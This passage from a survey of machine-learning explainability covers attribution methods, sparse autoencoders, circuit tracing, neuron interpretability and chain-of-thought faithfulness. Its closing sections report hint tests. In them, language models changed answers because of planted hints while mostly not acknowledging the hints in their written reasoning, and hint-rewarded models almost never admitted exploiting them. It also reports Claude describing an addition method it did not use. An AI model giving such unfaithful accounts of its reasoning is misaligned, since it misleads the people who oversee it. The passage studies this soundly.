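The two rows rank the inputs in opposite orders, and both are exactly right. One more late payment would raise the log-odds more than one more inquiry would, but the applicant's eight inquiries have together raised them more than the single late payment has.

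This matches a pattern that Krishna and colleagues found in the COMPAS data. The gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed closely with integrated gradients, but methods from different rows of the table disagreed strongly. Krishna and colleagues suggest that the true explanation is harder to find for complex models, so each method makes different errors. Such errors may well add to the disagreement, but the methods disagree in the lender's sum even though none of them has made an error.

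Sarpong and Commey think that asking which of two explanations is correct is usually the wrong question, because each depends on its own assumptions. *GRANITE* (2026) instead searches for regions of the data where explanations agree even though they hide inputs or divide joint effects differently. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains the model itself so that explanation tools agree more about it. Agreement is weak evidence of faithfulness, however, since two tools can share a limitation.

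Explanations can also differ because the models differ. *Can we Agree?* (Poiret, Grigis and colleagues, 2023) found that SHAP explanations of comparably accurate models varied widely with fewer than 128 training cases and became more alike with more data. More data may not help if two inputs are closely correlated. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) describes a credit model in which retraining can change whether income or the debt-to-income ratio ranks as the most important input. Each explanation may still be faithful to its own model.

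### What attributions cannot reveal

An applicant may want to know whether using less credit would lower the risk score. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that SHAP and integrated gradients can't reliably answer such questions for models as flexible as neural networks. Their proof covers every attribution method with two properties:

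- **Completeness.** The contributions add up to the model's score for the case minus its average score for the reference cases.
- **Linearity.** If the model is a sum of separate functions of single inputs, each input gets the contribution it would get if its function were the whole model.

Integrated gradients and the interventional version of SHAP have both properties. The theorem also assumes that the input varies continuously around its current value and that some reference cases lie outside the range the user is asking about. Its second assumption is that the class of models is rich enough to include models that behave in any specified way inside that range and follow straight lines outside it. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this second assumption, but linear models don't.

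The proof constructs two models that behave differently near the applicant but receive the same contribution.

1. Choose two opposite behaviours for the range in question, such as a score that rises with credit use and one that falls.
2. Build each model as a sum of separate functions. By linearity, only the function for credit use affects that input's contribution.
3. By completeness, the contribution must equal this function's value for the applicant minus its average over the reference cases.
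4. Change the function's slope outside the range until that average takes any value you like. The behaviour inside the range stays the same.
5. Do this for both models, aiming for the same contribution.

In this example, the score depends only on credit use. The applicant uses 50% of the available credit, and the single reference applicant uses 10%. Straight lines join the points.

| Credit use | Model A | Model B |
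|---|---|---|
| 10% (reference) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 50% (applicant) | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 60% | 0.4 | 0.2 |

SHAP and integrated gradients both give credit use a contribution of 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 under both models. But cutting credit use to 40% would lower the applicant's score under Model A and raise it under Model B. Anyone who sees only the 0.2 must give the same advice in both cases, and will be wrong in one of them.

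Bilodeau and colleagues express this as a limit on any test that uses only the attribution. They add the test's worst-case chance of recognising a rising model to its worst-case chance of recognising a falling one. A perfect test would score 2 and a coin toss scores 1, but for complete and linear attribution methods the total cannot exceed 1.

Sarpong and Commey cite this theorem to show that disagreement among methods is unavoidable, but the theorem concerns a different problem. In the example, the two methods agree perfectly, but neither answers the applicant's question.

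The result matters because people use attributions this way. Bilodeau and colleagues mention a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's measured benefit. In general, a contribution of zero doesn't show that changing an input would not change the output, and a positive contribution doesn't show that increasing the input would raise the output.

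A worst-case theorem may not matter in practice if training rarely produces the kind of model it relies on. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets. They changed one input at a time by up to 10% of its range, then tested whether the attributions could predict the direction of the effect on the output, or whether the output was sensitive to the change. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every test. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images.

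#### What the theorem leaves open

The gradient is not a complete method, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient always shows whether the output is sensitive to an input, provided the change in that input is small enough. In the example, the gradient is positive for Model A at 50% and negative for Model B. How small the change must be depends on the model, and a user can't work that out from the gradient alone.

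A lender can avoid the problem by running the model again with the changed input. Entering 40% shows whether the score falls to 0.2 or rises to 0.4. This takes many more runs when many inputs may change together. Bilodeau and colleagues consider ten pixels that might contain a watermark, and a model whose output can't change faster than its inputs. About 20,000 runs would detect more than 90% of the models whose output moves by more than 1% when the pixels change by 5%, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

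Knowing more about the model can also make an attribution useful. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model could behave on other cases more than the prediction alone does. They prove that SHAP is uninformative if the model could be any decision tree, but informative if the tree is known to be shallow enough. Similarly, gradients become informative if the model's slopes and curvature are small.

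In the credit example, suppose the lender guarantees that the score never changes by more than 0.06 for a 10-point change in credit use. The score can then rise by at most 0.18 between 10% and 40%. Since the total rise from 10% to 50% is 0.2, the last 10 points must add at least 0.02, so cutting credit use to 40% would certainly help. A looser limit of 0.1 would allow both Model A and Model B, and the attribution would again not show whether the cut would raise or lower the score.

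Attributions are most informative about models that are already fairly simple, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to combine a very complex model with a simple explanation. The guarantee also has to come from someone who has checked the model. A model's owner can influence the output of explanation tools, and Günther and colleagues note that auditing such explanations afterwards is hard.

### Must a simpler explanation be wrong?

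Rudin argues that an explanation simpler than the black box must be wrong somewhere, and she therefore distrusts both the explanation and the black box. But her argument applies only to explanations meant to reproduce the whole model. The statement "Cutting this applicant's credit use from 50% to 40% would lower the score by 0.1" is much simpler than Model A and entirely true of it.

An approximation can be wrong everywhere and still answer a narrow question correctly. The global surrogate in the earlier lending example missed every applicant's score by 0.1 but still identified exactly which applicants would be refused. The lender can also run the original model to check whether a narrow claim based on the surrogate is correct.

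Rudin's objection still applies when a reader mistakes which question an explanation answers. The contribution of 0.2 is a correct comparison with someone who uses 10% of their credit, but an applicant could easily read it as advice to use a little less. In Rudin's example of a dog photograph, the heat map for "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the one for "transverse flute". Even if both maps correctly locate the network's evidence, they can't explain why the network would choose the dog over the flute.

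She suggests calling such outputs "trends" or "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. Renaming them would be more honest, but stating the comparison in the notice ("relative to an applicant who uses 10% of their credit") would probably help the applicant more.

### Explanations as a source of hypotheses

In science, an explanation can be useful without being right about the model. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) argues that researchers can learn from approximate explanations if they state the limits of the approximation and test the resulting ideas against the world. Scientists already learn from simplified models they know are false in places.

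Oh's main example is a study of type 2 diabetes by Klein and colleagues, who used neural networks and several explanation methods to analyse stained pancreas tissue. The best network relied on nerve structures and two kinds of hormone-producing cells other than the insulin-producing beta cells that usually get the attention. The explanations also led the researchers to measure the distance between fat cells and the islets, the clusters of cells that make the pancreas's hormones. This distance was significantly shorter in people with diabetes after the researchers adjusted for age, sex and body mass index.

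This seems the strongest case for post-hoc explanation, because the finding no longer depends on the tool. If the heat maps had been unfaithful, the researchers might have wasted time measuring the wrong thing, but the distances they measured would still be real. A rejected applicant doesn't have this protection if nobody checks the reasons in the notice.

Oh also argues more generally that people accept a readable model, which is a simplification of the world, when it is close enough. By the same reasoning, they should be willing to accept an explanation that is close enough to a black box. The comparison is fair up to a point, but with a readable model the only gap is between the model and the world. A post-hoc explanation adds a second gap, between the explanation and the model, and errors can enter at both. Oh acknowledges that the defence rests mainly on one case study and gives no measure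 of how close is close enough.

#### A faithful explanation of a reliable model

Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that even if a model predicted very well and an explanation described it faithfully, this wouldn't show how the world works. Researchers judge a model's reliability by comparing its predictions with outcomes, and an explanation's faithfulness by comparing it with the model. Neither comparison involves the mechanism that produces the outcomes.

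Oh and Jin develop the argument through three cases, the first of which is real. Networks trained to detect a viral lung infection from chest X-rays did well on held-out images, but heat maps showed that they relied partly on the printed markers that label the left or right side of the body. Swapping these markers between images changed the output far more than swapping random patches did, which confirmed that the maps were faithful. The markers predicted infection only because the positive and negative images came from different sources, and the networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals.

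In the second case, testing at new hospitals doesn't help. Suppose sick patients everywhere lie in a slightly different position from healthy ones. A network that detects the position and a network that detects the disease will then make the same predictions for every patient anyone can find. To tell the networks apart, researchers would need a sick patient lying the way healthy patients do, and would have to know enough about the disease to arrange or simulate one.

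In the third case, the model is right about every possible input. Someone might train a network to predict the results of a mechanical calculator, which adds by carrying the 1. The network might instead add as Claude did, with one path for the rough size of the sum and another for its last digit. Even if all its answers were correct, a faithful explanation of how the network adds would be wrong about how the calculator does.

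Oh and Jin conclude that post-hoc explanations can suggest how something might work, but can't establish how it does work without other evidence. Even a suggestion needs some support from existing theory, or a possible test, before it deserves attention. The diabetes example is compatible with this. The tissue measurements support the claim that fat cells lie closer to the islets in people with diabetes, but it would take experiments to find out whether those fat cells impair the islets.

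The argument favours readable models less than it may appear to. An additive model shows exactly how it calculates its predictions, but Zhang and colleagues found that it can predict well while showing an effect that doesn't exist. A lender has the same difficulty whether or not its model is readable. "Late payment" can be a faithful reason for a refusal because the refusal depended on the model. But if the lender also tells the applicant that automatic payments will make default less likely, it needs evidence about borrowers.

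## Reading the internal computation of language models

Feature attribution divides credit for a model's output among its inputs. A language model's inputs are tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but the steps it takes to reach an answer can involve concepts that the text doesn't mention. For example, Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Feature attribution would probably give high scores to "Dallas" and "capital" whether the model had first worked out that Dallas is in Texas or had simply memorised how such sentences end, because both routes depend on the same words.

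Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for the missing step inside the model. They found activity that represented Texas and replaced it with the activity that represents California in a similar sentence about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". So the model did use an intermediate step, although they also found signs of a shortcut alongside it.

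Long answers are harder to explain because a language model writes one token at a time, and each new token depends on the prompt and everything the model has written so far. A 500-token answer therefore needs 500 attributions, and many of them will trace a token back to the model's earlier words, which also need explaining.

Internal tools are meant to find the intermediate quantities a model computes and how each affects the next. The simplest is a probe, a small model that predicts some quantity from the network's internal activity. In *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass*, Gupta, Sethi and Kumar (2026) gave the tabular foundation model TabPFN data generated by z = ab + c, and a linear probe recovered the product ab from its middle layers. But a probe finds only the quantities researchers choose to look for, and the network may not use every quantity a probe can recover.

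### Sparse autoencoders

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, which it passes from layer to layer. Attention layers update the list with information from other tokens. Multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers update it using neurons. Each neuron computes a single number, called its activation, and adds a fixed pattern to the list in proportion to that number.

Reading a network one neuron at a time is difficult because many neurons seem to respond to unrelated inputs. One neuron in an early image network responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. The standard explanation has been superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons and each neuron ends up helping to represent many concepts.

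A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo this mixing. It describes the first network's activity x, for one token at one layer, as a sum of features:

x̂ = Σ aᵢdᵢ

The direction dᵢ is the pattern that belongs to feature i, with its length fixed at 1, and aᵢ is how active the feature is for this token, which is never below zero. There are usually many more features than numbers in x. Training minimises

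‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ aᵢ

averaged over a large amount of text. The first term is the reconstruction loss. The second is the sparsity penalty, which leaves nearly all features inactive for any one token. A feature has no name at first. Researchers read the passages that activate it most strongly, or have another language model read them, and suggest a name such as "Texas".

Suppose x has two numbers, and there are three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activity (0.6, 0.8) could be the third feature at strength 1, or the first at 0.6 together with the second at 0.8. Both reconstruct it perfectly, but the penalty is λ for the third feature alone and 1.4λ for the other two together, so training favours the third. That is a sensible guess if the network rarely uses many concepts at once. But if this text involved the first two concepts, the explanation is wrong even though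 the reconstruction loss is zero.

The penalty also removes information. For a single feature with true strength s, the estimated strength a that minimizes (s − a)² + λa is s − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, a feature of strength 1 shrinks to 0.9, and one of strength 0.1 or less shrinks to zero. Later designs avoid most of this shrinking but still lose some information.

To measure how much of the computation the features fail to cover, researchers run the language model with x̂ in place of x and see how much worse its predictions become. When OpenAI did this with GPT-4 in 2024, using an autoencoder with 16 million features, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. This loss doesn't affect users, because the original model still produces their answers.

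### Circuit tracing

A list of active features doesn't show how one leads to another. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) presents the five-step method behind the Dallas result.

1. Train a replacement for the model's MLP layers. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. Each of its features reads the model's activity at one layer and helps to predict what the neurons in that layer and all later ones will output.
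2. Run the original model on one prompt, hold its attention patterns fixed, and correct the replacement's errors at every layer.
3. Draw a graph in which every active feature is a node. The arrow from feature s to feature t has the strength aₛ × w, where w is the weight between them.
4. Keep only the nodes and arrows that most affect the output, and group features with similar roles by hand.
5. Suppress or activate features in the original model, and check whether the effects match the graph.

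The transcoder's training loss has the same two parts as before, except that the penalty for each feature is tanh(c × ‖dᵢ‖ × aᵢ), where c is a constant. This function levels off, so a very active feature adds hardly more to the penalty than a moderately active one, and the penalty does little to shrink large activations.

In the graph, the values on the arrows into a feature add up exactly to its input. If a "Texas" feature has activation 3 and a weight of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature, it contributes 1.5 to that feature's input. An EBM's contributions also add up exactly, but an EBM makes the prediction itself, while the graph describes a replacement for the language model.

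For a small 18-layer model, the largest transcoder had 10 million features, of which about 88 were active per token. Without the corrections in step 2, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of prompts. These prompts were harder than ordinary text, because Ameisen and colleagues kept only those where the original model predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they used 30 million features, with about 235 active per token, and the normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the small model.

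The corrections make the two models' outputs match exactly on the prompt under study, but only by adding back whatever the replacement missed. These corrections appear in the graph as error nodes, which nobody can interpret. As with a surrogate for a lending model, matching outputs don't show that the replacement computes them in the same way as the original.

The interventions in step 5 are better evidence. In one test, Lindsey and colleagues described a patient who was 30 weeks pregnant, with high blood pressure, abdominal pain and raised liver enzymes, and asked the model which other symptom a doctor should ask about. The model suggested visual disturbances. The graph linked the prompt to this answer through features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy not named in the prompt. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model suggested loss of appetite, which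 is common in gallbladder disorders, the other diagnosis it had represented.

These tests support a graph's overall structure more than its details. Researchers usually suppressed whole groups of features, at the layers where doing so had the largest effect. For pairs of single features, the graph's estimate of the first feature's influence on the second had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching off the first feature in the original model. The same disturbance had similar effects on the replacement model and the original model one layer later, but the differences grew over further layers.

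#### How Claude adds

Addition gave some of the clearest results, because researchers could check each feature against all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Claude adds 36 and 59 along two paths, one for the rough size of the sum and one for its last digit. Both depend on what Ameisen and colleagues call lookup-table features. One such feature is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and it promotes answers that end in 5. Another is active when the numbers are near 36 and near 60, and it leads to a feature for sums near 92. The combined effect of these features is to favor 95, the correct answer.

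Suppressing the features for the final 6 made the model answer 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the ones place, and left the path that estimates the answer's rough size mostly intact. Suppressing the features for the final 9 made it answer 91. Adding 6 and 6 in the ones place would have given 92, so this explanation is incomplete.

The 6-and-9 feature is also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helps the model predict the year 1995, which is 36 years after 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced it with the 9-and-9 feature, the prediction changed to 1998.

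They also traced the conversation in which the model described carrying the 1 and found the same features behind its answer of 95. Attributing the answer to input tokens could not have exposed this mismatch between the model's description and its computation, because "36" and "59" matter under either method.

People can still misread a feature. Ameisen and colleagues mistook the 6-and-9 feature for one that detects sums ending in 5 when they looked only at example texts. The same computation may also have more than one good description. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark studied three other models and concluded that these models represent numbers on a helix and add them by a method like turning the hands of a clock. Ameisen and colleagues think their own features show essentially the same method at high and low precision.

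#### Where the method fails

Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published cases come from that quarter, and some of the failures have known causes.

Because the method holds attention patterns fixed, it can't explain them. In one test, the model had to answer a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. It answered B, but the graph showed only that a feature had marked B as correct, not how the model recognised the right year. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later extended the graphs to explain attention as well.

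Unusual text causes a different failure. When a user asked for malware in scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so researchers could not trace why the model refused. The graphs also omit inactive features, even though a model sometimes gives an answer because a feature stayed off. In Claude, features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features. To explain why Claude invented a fact, a researcher may need to know what kept the "can't answer" features inactive.

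Even a successful graph can be too complicated for anyone but a specialist. Pruning typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained, but it can still leave hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows.

### Negative results for sparse autoencoders

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoder features were worse than linear probes at detecting harmful requests unlike those in the training data. Researchers had hoped the features would generalise better because they came from the model itself, whereas a probe needs labelled examples of what it should detect. The team decided to give sparse autoencoder research a lower priority.

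Other researchers trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights, much as Adebayo and colleagues had scrambled image networks to test heat maps. Some features of trained models clearly reflected something the models had learned, but the usual summary scores were often not enough to show this. A high score for readable features is therefore weak evidence that the features describe a learned computation.

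The features can also be too narrow. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Each feature covered only some of the contexts, and features became narrower as the transcoder grew. A larger transcoder captures more of the model's computation but breaks it into smaller pieces, which researchers must group by judgement.

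In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) describes how Anthropic's team has since shifted from trying to decompose models completely to work that could help with safety within about 18 months, such as monitoring internal activity for misbehaviour. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people learn less by reading what it writes.

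*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) uses a newer tool, the Jacobian lens, to list the concepts that a model is ready to put into words at a given point, including some that never appear in its output. The tool could alert a developer to an unspoken concept without explaining the whole computation.

### Weight-sparse transformers

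A developer can train a model with fewer connections so that it is easier to interpret, instead of only analyzing it after training. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), from OpenAI, does this for transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Training forces most of the weights to zero, so each neuron connects to only a few others. Unlike in a concept bottleneck model, the developer doesn't choose the concepts in advance.

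The researchers tested the models on simple tasks, such as closing quoted text in computer code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while the rest, called the circuit, still performed it. In the quotation circuit, one neuron detects a quotation mark and another distinguishes single from double marks. An attention step then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text.

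Circuits in the sparse model were, on average across the tasks, about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with a comparable loss on ordinary text. A circuit that can do the task is not necessarily what the full model relies on, so the researchers also removed the circuit, leaving everything else in place, and performance dropped severely. These two tests correspond to sufficiency and comprehensiveness, applied to parts of the network instead of inputs.

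However, at a given model size, setting more weights to zero makes circuits smaller and easier to read but makes predictions worse. Larger models improve this tradeoff, but the researchers had trouble keeping circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and some current language models have trillions. The sparse models also needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of similar ability, which a comparison at equal loss leaves out. A developer with a fixed budget would get a far weaker model by making it sparse.

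One possible solution is to train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with linear maps, or "bridges", that translate between their internal activity. The two models can then exchange layers and still predict text well. A developer could keep using the dense model and study the sparse one to explain it, but the explanation would again describe a substitute, and the developer would need to test how faithfully it represents the dense model.

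Later work suggests that sparse models can also be understood at the level of single weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) explains a substantial share of the nonzero weights, a far larger share than in dense models.

### Are single neurons readable after all?

Both approaches assume that the neurons of an ordinary model are too tangled to read. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argued that this assumption was mostly mistaken. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped gather the original evidence for the assumption. A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

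The new estimate comes from preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, which treat a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 90% of these halves have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata acknowledges that the figures depend on the cutoff for weak activations and on what counts as one job.

Part of the argument is that a neuron's seemingly unrelated functions can share a history. One neuron first detected the letter sequence "iy", came to detect "diy", and then also responded to "do it yourself", which contains neither sequence. Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it combined unrelated functions at random.

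Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1, an image network whose last layer had seemed to contain almost no interpretable neurons. The new version had the same size and training data, but it used architectural changes that other designers had introduced to help deep layers learn. In its last layer, 99% to 100% of the neurons were easy to interpret. If this is typical, some of the difficulty in interpreting neurons came from poor training and can be removed without reducing accuracy.

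Looking at what a neuron adds, instead of what activates it, also makes some neurons seem less like a mix of unrelated concepts. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, describes a neuron in a Llama model that is active for both a password-cracking tool and the fourth Gospel. It adds "John" in both cases, because the tool is called John the Ripper. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled. Facts were more spread out, so the researchers usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented related concepts.

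Neurons also compare well with learned features in some tests. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons are as sparse a basis for tracing circuits as sparse autoencoder features. A year earlier, Ameisen and colleagues had found transcoder features clearly better than neurons, so the result seems to depend on the model and how the comparison is measured.

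#### How many neurons an explanation needs

Readable neurons would be of little use if every answer depended on all of them. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested whether this was true of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sends each token to a few groups of neurons called "experts". Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. If the loss had started at 2.0, for example, the typical probability the model gave to the correct next token would have fallen from 13.5% to 12.8%.

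Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron they studied. Using a description, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Predicting the activation token by token was harder. Replacing the real activations with predicted ones recovered 73% of the performance that could be restored after the neuron was switched off. They accept that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

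In a reply, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, points out that the 92.2% leaves out a group of neurons that processes every token. With that group included, Goodfire's rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. The reply also reports how many neurons 23 open models need for each token if the loss may rise by at most 2.9%. These are the results for the families without experts:

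| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons, with the share falling from 37.9% to 21.5% in Gemma 3. But the number of neurons a person would have to read still rises, because the total grows much faster than the share falls.

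#### What this means for the cost in accuracy

If most neurons are readable, a developer can study the accurate model without retraining it in a sparse form or replacing part of it with learned features, so its accuracy would stay the same. The 2.9% rise in loss only estimates how much an explanation misses when it leaves out the weak activations. It is an average over all tokens, and the rise could be much larger on the few that determine an answer.

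Neurons are already useful for some practical tasks. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neurons can be used to steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods, but are usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples. All these results come from open models. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) notes that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether they apply to models with unpublished designs.

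Reading the activations would be the larger task. The largest Gemma 3 model has 286,000 neurons per token, so a 100-token answer involves more than 28 million activations. Software would have to select and summarise them, and the summary could be unfaithful even if every neuron's description were correct.

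## Written reasoning as an explanation

Most leading language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. This text seems to remove the conflict between accuracy and explainability, because it often makes the answer more accurate and also looks like an explanation of it. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave algebra problems to a model with 175 billion parameters. It chose the right answer 28% of the time when it answered at once and 43% of the time when it reasoned first. A lender that adds SHAP to XGBoost gets explanations without losing accuracy, but here accuracy rose by 15 percentage points when the model wrote out its reasoning.

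Written reasoning doesn't always improve accuracy. With it, the same model's accuracy fell from 71% to 66% on HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the best ending for a passage. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) compares reasoning models with ordinary ones from the same series on questions about people's beliefs and intentions. The reasoning models did clearly better on one benchmark, but the ordinary models scored higher in every pairing on another.

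Even when the text raises accuracy, it may misreport how the model reached its answer, as Claude's account of carrying the 1 did. The risk depends partly on whether the model can reach the answer without the text.

### Text the model needs and text that only justifies

A language model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many dependent steps it can carry out before it produces the next token. If it writes down an intermediate result, it can use that result when producing later tokens and so carry out more dependent steps in total.

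One of Lanham and colleagues' examples is a multiple-choice question about a population in which 30% own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model wrote that 0.24 × 0.3 is 7.2% and chose that option. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the model's text, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't an option, and chose 4.67% instead. Its answer therefore depended on the text. If a model can't do such a calculation without writing it out, the text has to contain roughly the right steps for the answer to be right.

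On an easy question, the model may compute its answer internally before it writes anything. Lanham and colleagues call the reasoning it then writes post-hoc reasoning. This differs from a post-hoc explanation, which comes from a separate tool. The reasoning may still be accurate, since the model may have used the same facts internally. But the answer would be the same if the reasoning were false, so a correct answer is not evidence that the reasoning is faithful.

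Even when a model needs its written reasoning to reach an answer, that reasoning can omit other factors that affected the answer. For example, a model that assesses loan applications might correctly calculate an applicant's debts in writing and use the result, but also take the applicant's postcode into account without mentioning it. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) therefore sets three conditions for faithful reasoning, where P is the prompt, C is the written reasoning and A is the answer.

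- **Sufficiency:** H(A | C) is low. H measures uncertainty, so someone who reads only the reasoning can predict the answer.
- **Completeness:** I(P; A | C) ≈ 0. I measures shared information, so for someone who has read the reasoning, the prompt adds nothing about the answer.
- **Necessity:** changing C changes A.

The loan example can meet the first and third conditions but fail the second. Post-hoc reasoning can meet the first two but fail the third.

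### Cutting and altering the reasoning

Lanham and colleagues tested whether the reasoning was necessary by cutting each text after every sentence in turn, asking the model for its answer, and counting how often that answer differed from the one it gave after the full text. In a second test, another model inserted a mistake into one sentence, and the original model continued from there. The last two columns below give the approximate share of answers that changed, averaged over the places where the researchers cut or altered the text.

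| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Changed by cutting | Changed by a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Logic questions (LogiQA) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Passage endings (HellaSwag) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 59% | 63% | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Easy science questions (ARC Easy) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

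On the easy science questions, the reasoning had almost no effect on the answers. But the gain in accuracy from reasoning is a poor predictor of how much a model uses its text. Reasoning raised accuracy on the logic questions by only one point, yet the answers depended on it more than they did on any other task except algebra. On HellaSwag, the reasoning influenced the answers but made them less accurate overall, so explainability again conflicts with accuracy on that task.

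Lanham and colleagues also tested whether the benefit of the written reasoning came from something other than its content. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots gave no gain in accuracy, so the extra computing time alone didn't explain the benefit. Rewording it made little difference, which suggests the benefit didn't come from information encoded in the exact wording either.

A 2023 study found that larger models produced less faithful reasoning on most tasks. The same task is easier for a larger model, so the model may depend less on its written reasoning. Consistent with this, the models relied less on their reasoning for easier addition problems. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (October 2026) reports instead that larger models follow their reasoning steps more, so the 2023 result may not hold for current models.

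Some steps in a piece of written reasoning can also affect the answer more than others. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) corrupts steps at different positions and removes everything after them. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) describes a test of this kind in which steps stopped affecting the answer 70% to 85% of the way through. If that is typical, someone who skips to the end of a long text reads the steps that affect the answer least.

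Alteration tests can underrate good reasoning, because a model that corrects an inserted mistake will give its original answer, just like a model whose answer doesn't depend on its written reasoning. The tests can also overrate reasoning, because a model's answer can depend closely on the written reasoning and still be influenced by something it doesn't mention.

### Planting a hint

Researchers use hint tests to look for such omissions. Turpin and colleagues introduced these tests in 2023, showing that suggested answers and other biasing features in a prompt changed models' answers without appearing in the models' reasoning. The usual procedure has four steps.

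1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as "a Stanford professor believes the answer is C".
3. Keep the cases in which the model switched to the hinted option.
4. Count how often the reasoning in those cases acknowledges the hint.

In 2025, Anthropic researchers found that when models used a hint in the prompt to reach an answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Models rewarded during training for exploiting hints mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

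Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, which also recounts these earlier results, extended the test to 12 open-weight models, several of them released in late 2025 or early 2026. Six kinds of hint on 498 questions produced 10,276 switched answers. These are the results for half the models:

| Model | Accuracy without hints | Acknowledged, by a single judge | Acknowledged, by keywords and a panel |
|---|---|---|---|
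| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 90.9% | 89.9% | 97.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.9% | 74.8% | 94.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.0% | 84.9% | 94.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 84.6% | 68.3% | 98.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 79.0% | 56.3% | 66.5% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 71.8% | 39.7% | 37.1% |

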